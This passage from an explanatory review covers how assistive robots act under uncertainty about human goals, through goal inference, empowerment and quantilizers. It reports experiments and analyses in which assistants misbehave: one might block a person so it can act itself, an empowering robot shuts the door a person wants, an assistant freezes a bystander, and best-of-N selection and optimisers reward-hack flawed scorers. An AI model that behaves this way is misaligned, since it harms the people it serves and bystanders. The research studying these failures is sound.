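Real answers are noisier. Suppose the person answers with the same probabilities as before, choosing the long route with probability 0.88 if they mind and 0.27 if they don't. At a belief of 0.5, the answer is worth only about 0.25. At 0.77 it is worth nothing, because even an answer favouring the short route would only lower the belief to 0.35, and the robot would still go the long way. Two independent answers could lower the belief enough to change the route, and together they are worth about 0.10, but a robot that looks only one question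 ahead would miss that value.

The same answer can also guide many deliveries. Over ten mornings, a perfect answer at a belief of 0.5 is worth 5 if the robot would otherwise learn nothing, so asking on the first day could be worthwhile even if the question is fairly annoying.

### Why the exact plan is out of reach

Planning several questions and deliveries ahead is simplest if, as in Fern and colleagues' model, the person follows a fixed rule for choosing actions under each objective. The person is then part of the environment, and the robot faces what Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP, with θ as the hidden part of the state. The value of an action a at belief b is

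Q(b, a) = (expected reward of a) + γ · (expected value of V(b′))

where V(b′) is the value of the best action at the next belief b′, which depends on what the person does next. Information matters only through the second term. An action that makes the person's next move more revealing leads to sharper beliefs, and the robot can choose better from those.

Solving this equation means finding the best action for every belief the robot might reach. Describing a belief takes one number for two goals and 999 for a thousand, and the number of possible histories multiplies at every step. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof by Fern and Tadepalli that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for an assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject. Problems in this class have no known efficient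 solution. Fern and Tadepalli also proved that a simple greedy assistant has bounded regret in that setting, so an assistant can be useful without being optimal.

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) solved a small problem of this kind numerically. A person and a robot move around a grid of twelve cells and must repair two devices together. The person prefers to start with either the left or the right device, and the robot initially assigns each preference a probability of 0.5. To compute how the robot should help, the researchers needed a model of a person who already expects that help. They first worked out what the person would do if the person could also control the robot, and then removed that control. A temperature setting made the modelled person more or less erratic.

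On a laptop, the whole calculation took under two minutes for a person who always chose the best actions, and nearly two hours for the most erratic one. Ten people then played eight rounds of a computer game with each of three robots. They finished the task in 16% of rounds with the robot that planned for near-perfect partners, 81% with the one that planned for moderately erratic partners and 75% with the one that planned for the most erratic partners. Players often forgot to fetch a spare part, and the first robot got stuck when they turned back to get one because it had no plan for that.

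### Assuming that the answer will arrive

A robot arm that has to respond to a joystick fifty times a second can't plan for hours. Javdani and colleagues approximate the POMDP with a method called hindsight optimisation. For each possible goal g, the robot works out the cost of taking an action and then heading for that goal in the best way. It averages these costs over its belief:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

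Here x is the visible state of the world, u is the person's latest joystick input and a is the robot's action. An exact calculation would find the single plan with the lowest average cost over all the goals. Hindsight optimisation instead finds the best plan for each goal separately and averages their costs, as if the robot were certain to learn the goal immediately after its next action. It therefore never overestimates the future cost and often underestimates it.

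Hindsight optimisation assumes that the robot will learn the goal anyway, so the robot never gives up reward to find it out. Suppose the coffee robot has a belief of 0.5, waiting for a moment reduces the reward by 0.1 and asking a question reduces it by 0.2. Hindsight optimisation values the long route at −2, asking at −1.7 and waiting at −1.6, so the robot waits. As long as the person says nothing, the belief stays at 0.5 and the robot keeps waiting. An exact planner would take into account that waiting reveals nothing, so it would ask.

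Javdani and colleagues argue that this flaw matters little in shared control, where a person keeps steering and so keeps supplying information. The older approach, which they call predict-then-act, gives little or no help until the robot is confident of a single goal. In their feeding experiment, where the possible goals were three bites of food on a plate, a predict-then-act system took 29 seconds on average to become confident enough, and it helped only 31% of the time. The hindsight robot started helping at once, turning the fork downwards and moving towards all three bites, because those actions were useful whichever bite the person wanted.

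The robot's own help can distort its belief about what the person wants. If it moves the fork towards the bite it considers most likely and then treats that movement as evidence, it will become more and more confident in its guess. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the belief only from the person's joystick inputs.

In the first test, ten people with robotics experience each used a robot arm to grasp objects from a table. They finished faster and moved the joystick less with the hindsight method than with predict-then-act, but they felt less in control. They also tended to like the hindsight method less, although that difference was not significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

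Picking up food with a fork was a harder task, tested with results from 22 people. The hindsight method again beat predict-then-act on speed and effort, and this time people also ranked it higher, though not significantly above steering the arm without help. A fully autonomous robot was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. Accounting for uncertainty about the person's goal did not protect the hindsight method from camera errors. When the camera misjudged where a bite was, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

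### What it means to satisfy a belief

A robot can act on its belief about the objective by maximising expected reward, by choosing the route with the smallest worst-case loss, or by planning for the most likely objective and ignoring the rest. In the coffee example, these rules lead to different routes.

| Belief that the person minds | Highest expected reward | Smallest worst-case loss | Likeliest objective only |
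|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Short route | Long route | Short route |
| 0.4 | Long route | Long route | Short route |
| 0.8 | Long route | Long route | Long route |

Under the worst-case rule, the robot takes the long route at every belief above zero, so it would use the short one only if it were certain. Planning for the most likely objective ignores how bad each mistake would be.

The choice of rule also matters for tasks where order counts. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) describes a task by a set of candidate rules, each with a probability. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for order and timing. A companion paper, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), gives an example in which a robot sets a table with a fork, a bowl and a plate. Both candidate rules say the robot must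 never place the fork. The first, with probability 0.3, also says it must place the plate before the bowl. The second, with probability 0.7, says it must place the bowl, whether or not it places the plate.

Shah and colleagues propose four criteria for choosing what to do. Each gives +1 for a rule that the robot satisfies and −1 for a rule that it breaks, but they differ in which rules they include and how they weight them:

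- **Most likely** counts only the rule with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage** counts every rule equally.
- **Minimum regret** weights every rule by its probability.
- **Chance constrained** adds rules in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen level, then weights those by probability.

Despite its name, minimum regret is an average over the belief, not a worst-case measure. The table gives the scores for the small example, where the chance constraint allows a 10% risk of leaving out the true rule.

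| What the robot does | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bowl only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Places the fork | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both rules, so it ranks first under three of the criteria. Under the most-likely criterion, it ties with placing only the bowl, which has a 30% chance of being wrong.

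When no action satisfies every rule, maximum coverage and minimum regret can conflict. Shah and colleagues give an example with three rules, whose probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The robot can satisfy either the first two or the third. Maximum coverage leads it to satisfy the two unlikely rules, while minimum regret leads it to satisfy the likely one. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the rules come from several experts whose views should all count, and minimum regret when a robot has inferred the rules from one person's demonstrations.

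The researchers then had a robot learn from 30 demonstrations how to set a table with eight objects. Two plates and a bowl had to be placed in a fixed order, which left 6,720 correct ways to do the task. The robot's belief covered 25 candidate rules, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. They ran the resulting plans 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Candidate rules used | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders tried |
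|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely rule omitted part of the required order, so a robot that followed only that rule went wrong about half the time. Using the three most likely rules removed nearly all of these errors, even though the true rule was not one of them. However, a robot that tries to satisfy 25 rules at once has fewer ways to do the task.

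That loss of flexibility is a reason to ask even when the robot already has a safe plan. In the small example, the robot can satisfy both rules without knowing which is true, so an answer would not improve its score. But if the plate is in the dishwasher, the robot needs to know whether it can go ahead without it. In the companion paper, the robot carries out the version of the task whose estimated chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%, then asks the person whether the result is acceptable. In this example, it would place only the bowl. In the user study, 27 people each gave two demonstrations and judged three such attempts. The robot then set the table correctly in every test, although its most likely rule was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 people.

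### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot often starts with a reward function that a designer wrote and has to decide how much to trust it. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *Inverse Reward Design* as an alternative to taking the function literally. Shah and colleagues summarise the problem as inferring what the designer really wants from the proxy rewards they provide for a particular set of environments. The method uses the noisily rational model to treat writing a reward function as a choice among all those the designer could have written. Each option is worth as much to the designer as the behaviour it would produce in the environment they had in mind.

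Suppose a designer writes a reward that penalises route length but not passing a laptop. If the designer had in mind a workshop with no laptop in it, adding a laptop penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether the designer minds it passing a laptop. Its belief that the designer minds stays at 0.5, so when it meets a laptop in someone's home, it takes the longer route to avoid it.

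If the workshop did have a laptop on the short route, the missing penalty is evidence that the designer doesn't mind the robot passing laptops. Without the penalty, a designer who minds would have seen the robot go past the laptop, for a reward of −4 instead of −2. With β = 1 and a choice only between reward functions with and without the penalty, that designer would have left it out with probability 0.12, compared with 0.73 for a designer who doesn't mind. The robot's probability that the designer minds drops to 0.14, so it takes the short route.

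The robot therefore has to know which environment the designer was thinking about. If it wrongly assumes that there was a laptop in the workshop, it will mistake an oversight for a deliberate choice. Designers may also be wrong about how the robot will behave when given a reward, as in Mechergui and Sreedharan's examples, and then the robot will make the wrong inference even if it has the right environment. With more than a few features, the robot also can't list every reward the designer might have written, so it has to approximate the comparison.

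### Separating what is required from what is preferred

Part of the objective may be certain. The coffee has to reach the desk, whatever the person thinks about laptops. A single reward function weighs delivery against the laptop penalty, so a robot that overestimates the penalty might decide not to deliver the coffee when the long route is blocked.

In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) treat a task's requirements as hard constraints, which every plan must meet, and human preferences as soft constraints, which the robot tries to meet but can give up if they are too hard to satisfy or conflict with something else. The robot knows the hard constraints from the start and learns only the soft ones, so getting a preference wrong can make a delivery unpleasant but can't make the robot abandon it.

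Narcomey and colleagues divide a person's preferences into separate questions with a few possible answers each. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to learn whether a person wanted cupboards left open or closed, how often it should open them, and in what order it should do its chores. It learned this by asking which of two complete runs the person preferred. One choice often fits several explanations. If the preferred run closed the cupboards and also served the snacks before setting out the dishes, the person may have cared about either or both. The researchers therefore also tried training a neural network to predict the probability of each answer instead of naming a single set of preferences.

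Simulated people made all the choices in the tests. The approach also depends on designers correctly separating preferences from requirements. Keeping nuts off the worktop is a preference for most people but a requirement for someone with a severe allergy. A robot that treats it as a soft constraint could violate it to save time.

### Planning with more goals than anyone can list

The methods so far work with a short list of goals or rules. Laidlaw and colleagues needed one that could handle their building game, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints and over 20,000 possible actions.

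Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, and because the shared reward also rose and fell with the person's moves. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant would gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

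Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the result and the reward of each move, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint knows neither. AssistanceZero trains one network to produce four outputs from everything that has happened so far:

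- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- the person's next action;
- the total future reward to expect;
- a first guess at the assistant's best action.

The assistant searches ahead, using the first two outputs to estimate the rewards and predict the person's replies. It then trains the network on what the search recommended and what actually happened, and repeats. The first output keeps the large number of possible goals manageable by predicting the block type at each location separately. With 1,100 locations and ten block types, this takes 11,000 numbers instead of one for each blueprint. However, separate probabilities for each location can't express a belief that the walls are either all brick or all wood.

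A simulated person building alone completed 71% of the house with 200 block actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the person completed 80% with 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. An assistant trained with the best version of PPO built only 7%. AssistanceZero's trained network did just as well without searching ahead, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from how it had learned.

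The result depends on how the person is simulated, because the assistant learns the best response to that model of a person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people. Models trained only to earn reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Models trained only to imitate people predicted them well but built too slowly, finishing about 41% of a house in ten minutes when people finished 80%. The best compromise was a model that used imitation to suggest actions and search to choose among them, and it finished 75%. An assistant trained with this model cut its simulated partner's actions from 245 to 179.

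The study with real people used that second assistant. After a practice build, each participant built the same house again under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the rest. Repeating the same house made the comparison between assistants fairer, but it also meant that participants already knew the plan well, and someone still deciding what to build would behave less like the model.

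### Acting so that the person reveals the goal

An exact planner would sometimes choose an action because of what the person's response would reveal. Javdani and colleagues saw it as an advantage that hindsight optimisation never does this. In shared control, choosing actions this way would mean pushing the person's arm to wherever their next movement would be most informative. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers.

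A robot can gather information less intrusively by doing the work that every likely goal requires. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* gives the example of a cook who might be making either a salad or a stew. Both need the same vegetables, so the robot can fetch them without committing to either dish. Once they are on the counter, the cook has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

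The paper calls such a moment a critical decision point. It measures how informative a state is by adding up, for every pair of goals, how much the person's likely next actions differ:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here H is the history so far, π_i is the distribution of next actions for someone with goal i, and D measures the difference between two distributions. The robot looks up to four actions ahead and scores each future by how many goals its actions would serve and how much it would change the robot's belief.

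In simulations with 30 recipes, which averaged 18.7 steps, the pair needed only 0.7 extra steps. When the robot chose actions mainly for how much they would teach it, the pair needed 7.0 extra steps, because the robot committed to specific ingredients too early. They needed 11.0 when it simply acted on its best guess and 9.5 when it ignored the history. However, the robot knew all 30 recipes in advance, and its simulated partners never made a mistake or changed their minds. The tests with a real arm consisted of two meals, with one of the researchers as the cook.

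### When the goal changes

Every method so far assumes that the objective stays the same, and a robot that has learned a preference well can be slow to notice when that preference changes. After five trips by the long route, the coffee robot's belief that the person minds is 0.997. If the person then buys a waterproof cover for the laptop and stops minding, the belief takes four short trips in a row to fall below one third. A robot that allows for a 5% chance of a change between trips is less certain after the first five, at 0.975, and needs only two short trips. It is also more likely to mistake two absent-minded short trips for a change in preference.

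When a person changes their goal halfway through a task, the robot also has to work out which of their earlier actions are still relevant. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cook who starts a berry smoothie and then decides on a fruit parfait. The berries and yogurt on the counter are useful for both, but switching on the blender made sense only for the smoothie. No recipe fits the cook's whole history of actions, but a robot that discards all of it loses what it learned from the berries.

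Their robot handles a change in three steps:

1. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether each could belong to some recipe. If none of them could, it infers that the goal has changed.
2. It drops past actions one at a time, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the remainder fits a recipe again. It keeps up to three such remainders.
3. It plans ahead from each remainder and chooses the action that is most useful across all of them.

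In the test with a real robot arm, the cook revealed the change by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot detected the change and began fetching ingredients for the parfait. A standard method that updates its belief from recent actions did not detect the change until the last step.

Ghose and colleagues also simulated all 870 ways of switching from one of 30 recipes to another. Their method identified the new goal sooner than the standard one, even when the cook made a mistake at one step in ten. When the goal never changed, both methods identified it at about the same point. Each simulated cook changed their mind at most once, and the robot again had a complete list of recipes.

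The test for a change works because some actions are inconsistent with a recipe. Preferences about how a robot does its job rarely rule anything out so clearly. A person could take either route whether or not they still mind the laptop, so no single trip proves that their preference has changed. The robot therefore has to rely on probabilities, and someone has to decide in advance how often people are likely to change their minds.

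## Helping without working out what the person wants

A robot that clears boxes out of a hallway helps anyone who wants to walk down it, wherever they are going. It needs no belief about their destination, so it can't guess wrong or be slow to notice a change of mind. An empowerment objective generalises this idea by having the robot increase the person's control over what happens next. A quantilizer instead pursues a modelled objective that may be wrong, but limits how far the robot strays from ordinary behaviour.

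### Counting what a person can bring about

Empowerment measures how much influence a person's actions have over future states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

E(s) = max over p of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the person's next few actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and p is a way of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. Because the formula takes the maximum over p, it measures what the person could do, however unlikely they are to do it.

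Someone in a room with one open door can stay or leave. If both actions always work, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the result, so the entropy of the result given the action is zero. The entropy of the result alone is highest when both results are equally likely, which gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With three open doors to three different rooms, there are four possible results, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

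| Doors the person can use | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One, which jams half the time | 0.32 |
| One | 1 |
| Three, two of them to the same room | 1.58 |
| Three, to different rooms | 2 |

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals guesses B and opens only that door. An empowering robot opens both B and C. It ignores A, which is too small for the person, and D, which leads to the same place as C.

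They then simulated a person trapped by blocks that only the robot could move, with 100 random goals for each starting position. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful runs.

| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
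| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of goals was short and correct. When it failed, the robot had usually put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, and neither of them moved again.

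Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander with a software copilot. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they instead used the spread of positions the lander reached in ten random simulated continuations. Adding this to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. The copilot was still rewarded for landing at the right site, which it couldn't see, so empowerment only supplemented a task objective. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot hovered and stopped people from landing, so choosing the weight required knowing that the players wanted to land.

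### Learning to empower someone

Random simulated continuations become less useful as tasks get more complicated. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead train the robot on records of what the person did and what followed. They also drop the maximum and measure the influence of the person's actual behaviour, which they call effective empowerment:

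E = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is a randomly drawn future state, with distant states less likely. The robot learns to increase this quantity as follows.

1. One neural network learns to match each moment, including the person's action, to the state that really came later, picking it out from states that followed other moments.
2. Another learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
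3. The difference between their scores estimates log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)], apart from a constant that does not affect the robot's choices. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information.
4. The robot uses the difference as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The robot therefore earns reward when the person's action makes the future easier to predict. In the grid task with five or more blocks, this approach worked much better than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than a robot moving at random. Myers and colleagues then tested their approach in three kitchens from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

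| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Random robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The method that inferred a reward never did noticeably better than random, so a method that beats it might not beat inference done well. In the kitchens, the robot's partner was a program trained to imitate people, and the robot could see all of the program's actions.

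### The theorem and the people it covers

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the average reward of noisily rational people whose reward functions differ, β is their rationality coefficient, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so a robot that raises effective empowerment, E, raises the lower bound on people's average reward. The result requires a discount factor close to 1 and a world in which every state remains reachable.

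The proof concerns a future so distant that a single action no longer directly affects the outcome. An action can still help to predict that future, but only because it reveals something about the person's reward function R, which shapes everything they do later. It follows that I(s⁺; a) can't exceed I(R; a). In the noisily rational model, people with little at stake choose almost at random, and random choices reveal nothing about R. Myers and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on I(R; a), the square of β/e times the expected reward, and the theorem follows.

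The robot never computes a belief about the person's objective, but the proof connects empowerment to reward through how much someone could learn about that objective by watching.

The theorem also needs a prior over reward functions. Myers and colleagues assume that a reward function, once shifted and rescaled, divides a fixed total among all the states, and that every division is equally likely. A person is then as likely to want coffee on the carpet as coffee on the desk. They say that the argument can work for other priors if the objective includes a correction favouring the states that people are more likely to want. To calculate that correction, a designer would have to know which states those are.

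J is an average over this whole population, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound for one person with a narrow aim. Once R is fixed, the person's actions carry no information about it, so the limit on I(R; a) is trivial. Effective empowerment can even rise when the person is made worse off. Suppose the three doors lead to a kitchen, a garden and a study, and the person assigns a value of 4 to being in the kitchen and 0 to being anywhere else. With β = 1 and all the doors open, they go to the kitchen 95% of the time. Because they are so predictable, effective empowerment for this one step is only 0.38 bits. If the robot shuts the kitchen door, they choose at random between the garden, the study and staying put, and effective empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. A robot trained with this person alone would therefore shut the kitchen door.

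Training on a varied population prevents this. If four kinds of people are equally common and each kind wants a different one of the four results, the pooled data gives 2 bits with every door open and 1.58 bits with the kitchen door shut. The original definition of empowerment gives the same values whoever is in the room, because it counts what the person could do.

Neither version suits someone who wants fewer options. A person trying to sleep may want all three doors shut, which reduces their empowerment from 2 bits to 0. Similarly, a family that decides to have a child can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. Myers and colleagues, who give this example, don't want an assistant to obstruct that decision, but a robot that maximised the family's empowerment might have a reason to.

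Other preferences don't affect empowerment. The person can do the same things afterwards whether the robot carries a mug high or low. In the coffee example, the robot has a reason to go round the laptop only if a spill would destroy it and so limit what the person could do later. The robot would then take the longer route for everyone, including people who don't mind the shorter one.

### What happens to a bystander

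Giving one person more control can leave another with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and bystander walk to their own goals, and each goal reappears elsewhere once reached. The assistant moves boxes to help the user, regardless of the effect on the bystander. Yang and colleagues say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

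They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained assistants with two objectives. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
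| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant that slightly helped the bystander as often as it slightly hurt them would therefore score about 50%, so the mid-range figures are hard to interpret. The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, and the 96% figure is clear evidence of harm.

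Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. According to their appendix, this assistant could observe the user's goal, so wrong guesses about the goal don't explain the result. The empowering assistant had less to gain from freezing anyone, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. This assumption protected the bystander, and a more accurate model of the bystander might remove that protection.

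In one layout, the empowerment assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, while the goal-directed assistant did not. In another, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and neither assistant had enough incentive to let them out.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. In 106 of a separate set of 110 layouts, the ordinary empowering assistant disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose. Choosing equal weights is a judgement about whose control matters, which can't be settled by measuring empowerment.

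### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

A robot can also keep a modelled objective but optimise it less strongly, since strong optimisation turns a small omission from the objective into serious harm. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for this purpose in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015).

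A quantilizer needs a base distribution D of how often each action occurs in ordinary behaviour, such as that of people doing the same job. It ranks the actions by the modelled objective, keeps the best fraction q of D, and picks an action from that fraction at random, weighted by D. With q = 0.1, its choice is like a random draw from the top tenth of ordinary attempts.

Restricting the choice to a tenth of the distribution makes each surviving action ten times as likely as before, and never more than that. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

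Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the modelled objective leaves out. Nobody has to know what c is, provided it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most ten times the ordinary one.

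Suppose the modelled objective scores coffee deliveries by speed, and the scores of ordinary deliveries are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The fastest 1 in 10,000 are reckless dashes that each do 100 units of harm that the score leaves out, and the rest do no such harm.

| q | Average score | Frequency of the dash | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
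| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | Every trip | 100 |

The robot gives up very little speed here because good deliveries are common. In a harder task, the limit that makes rare disasters unlikely also applies to rare successes. If one ordinary attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a 0.1-quantilizer can succeed in at most one attempt in 100.

The limit also applies to each choice separately. A robot that quantilizes two moves in a row can make a particular pair of moves 100 times as common as it ordinarily is, and it can make a particular sequence of twenty moves 10²⁰ times as common. Choosing a whole delivery at once avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole deliveries. MIRI lists repeated choices among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave badly.

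*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits cause another difficulty. Suppose the effects that the modelled objective leaves out do at most k net harm on average in ordinary behaviour. If their net effect is never a benefit, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If it can be a benefit of up to c, the guarantee drops by a further (1 − q)c/q, or 9c for q = 0.1. For example, people carrying coffee through the kitchen might notice that the stove is on and turn it off, while the fastest tenth rush past. Ordinary behaviour can then look harmless on average only because benefits like this offset its harms, and a quantilizer may lose those benefits without avoiding the harms.

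Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution and deliberately poor rewards. In one task, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forwards, and an optimiser made it lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimiser on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the one-legged robot, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task to which the guarantee applied.

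Some recent robots use a similar rule. They sample N possible motions from a trained controller and carry out the one with the highest score. No motion can become more than N times as likely, so N = 10 gives the same limit as q = 0.1. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested the rule on 60 simulated tasks with a scoring program that contained deliberate errors. Increasing N from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate scorer. On some tasks, more samples made the robot less successful. When it had to hand over a can of soda, its success rate fell from 50% with five samples to 10% with 75.

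Choosing at random with a preference for high scores worked modestly better than always taking the highest. With the best setting for each type of error, it raised safe completion with 75 samples by 4.3, 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points. This rule is not a quantilizer, but the experiment shows that a quantilizer's guarantee can be too weak to be useful. The controller broke a safety rule in 10.3% of episodes without any selection, so a guarantee of at most ten times that rate would allow a violation in every episode.

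### Whether the preference model is really gone

To calculate empowerment, a designer must decide which states count as different. Ten light switches can produce 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits, while three open doors give only 2 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment would therefore offer a person the switches over the doors, even if the person wanted to leave the room. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that such a gap can be arbitrarily large. The theorem of Myers and colleagues avoids this problem only because, under its prior, people care about the pattern of lights as much as about anything else. A designer who leaves the switches out of the state has judged that people don't care about them.

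Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider a control panel rewired so that every goal produces the wrong result. An observer could still tell the person's goal from the results, although the person never achieves it. Myers and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that people choose with full knowledge of how the robot will respond.

The alternative is to measure how likely the person is to achieve each of many possible goals. That requires a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explicitly assumes a model of human behaviour and bases its measure of human power on it. The model can account for people's limited rationality, which ordinary empowerment leaves out.

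*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method for coding assistants that relies on similar assumptions. The assistant writes the longest stretch of code that is sufficiently predictable according to a language model, then leaves the next decision to the programmer. It doesn't infer what the programmer is trying to build. But the language model's predictions are based on code that other programmers have written, so someone with an unusual design in mind will get conventional code.

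A quantilizer needs an explicit objective to rank actions, but its base distribution also contains information about preferences. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution they would trust, and suggests training a model on human actions. For example, people carrying cups often go round laptops because they or the owners would mind a spill, and a robot that samples from their behaviour picks up the habit without representing the reason. *MONA* (2025) adds that both the distribution and the right value of q are hard to set.

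The habit may also be wrong for the person the robot is serving. Suppose the base distribution comes from people who don't mind the laptop and take the short route 73% of the time. A quantilizer that ranks routes by length and uses q = 0.1 will take the short route every time. For someone who minds, with a penalty of 3 for each short trip, the average penalty under the base distribution is already 2.19 per trip. The guarantee only limits the quantilizer's average penalty to 21.9, which is no help when the worst possible penalty is 3. In a forum post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey states the underlying condition that people may forget to mention a failure in the objective but must not often commit it in their demonstrations. Quantilizers therefore protect against harms that are rare in ordinary behaviour, but provide almost no protection against an ordinary habit that one person dislikes.

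Both methods replace a model of one person with assumptions about people in general. This matters less when the person can correct the result themselves. A person can usually shut a door that an empowering robot has opened, but someone who wants the robot to carry the mug lower has to convey that preference to the robot. Empowerment is therefore most useful when the person does the task and the robot removes obstacles. It could also serve as a fallback for a robot that does infer goals. Du and colleagues note that in the trials where goal inference failed, with a block on the goal and the person waiting beside it, a robot that switched to empowerment would have moved the block.

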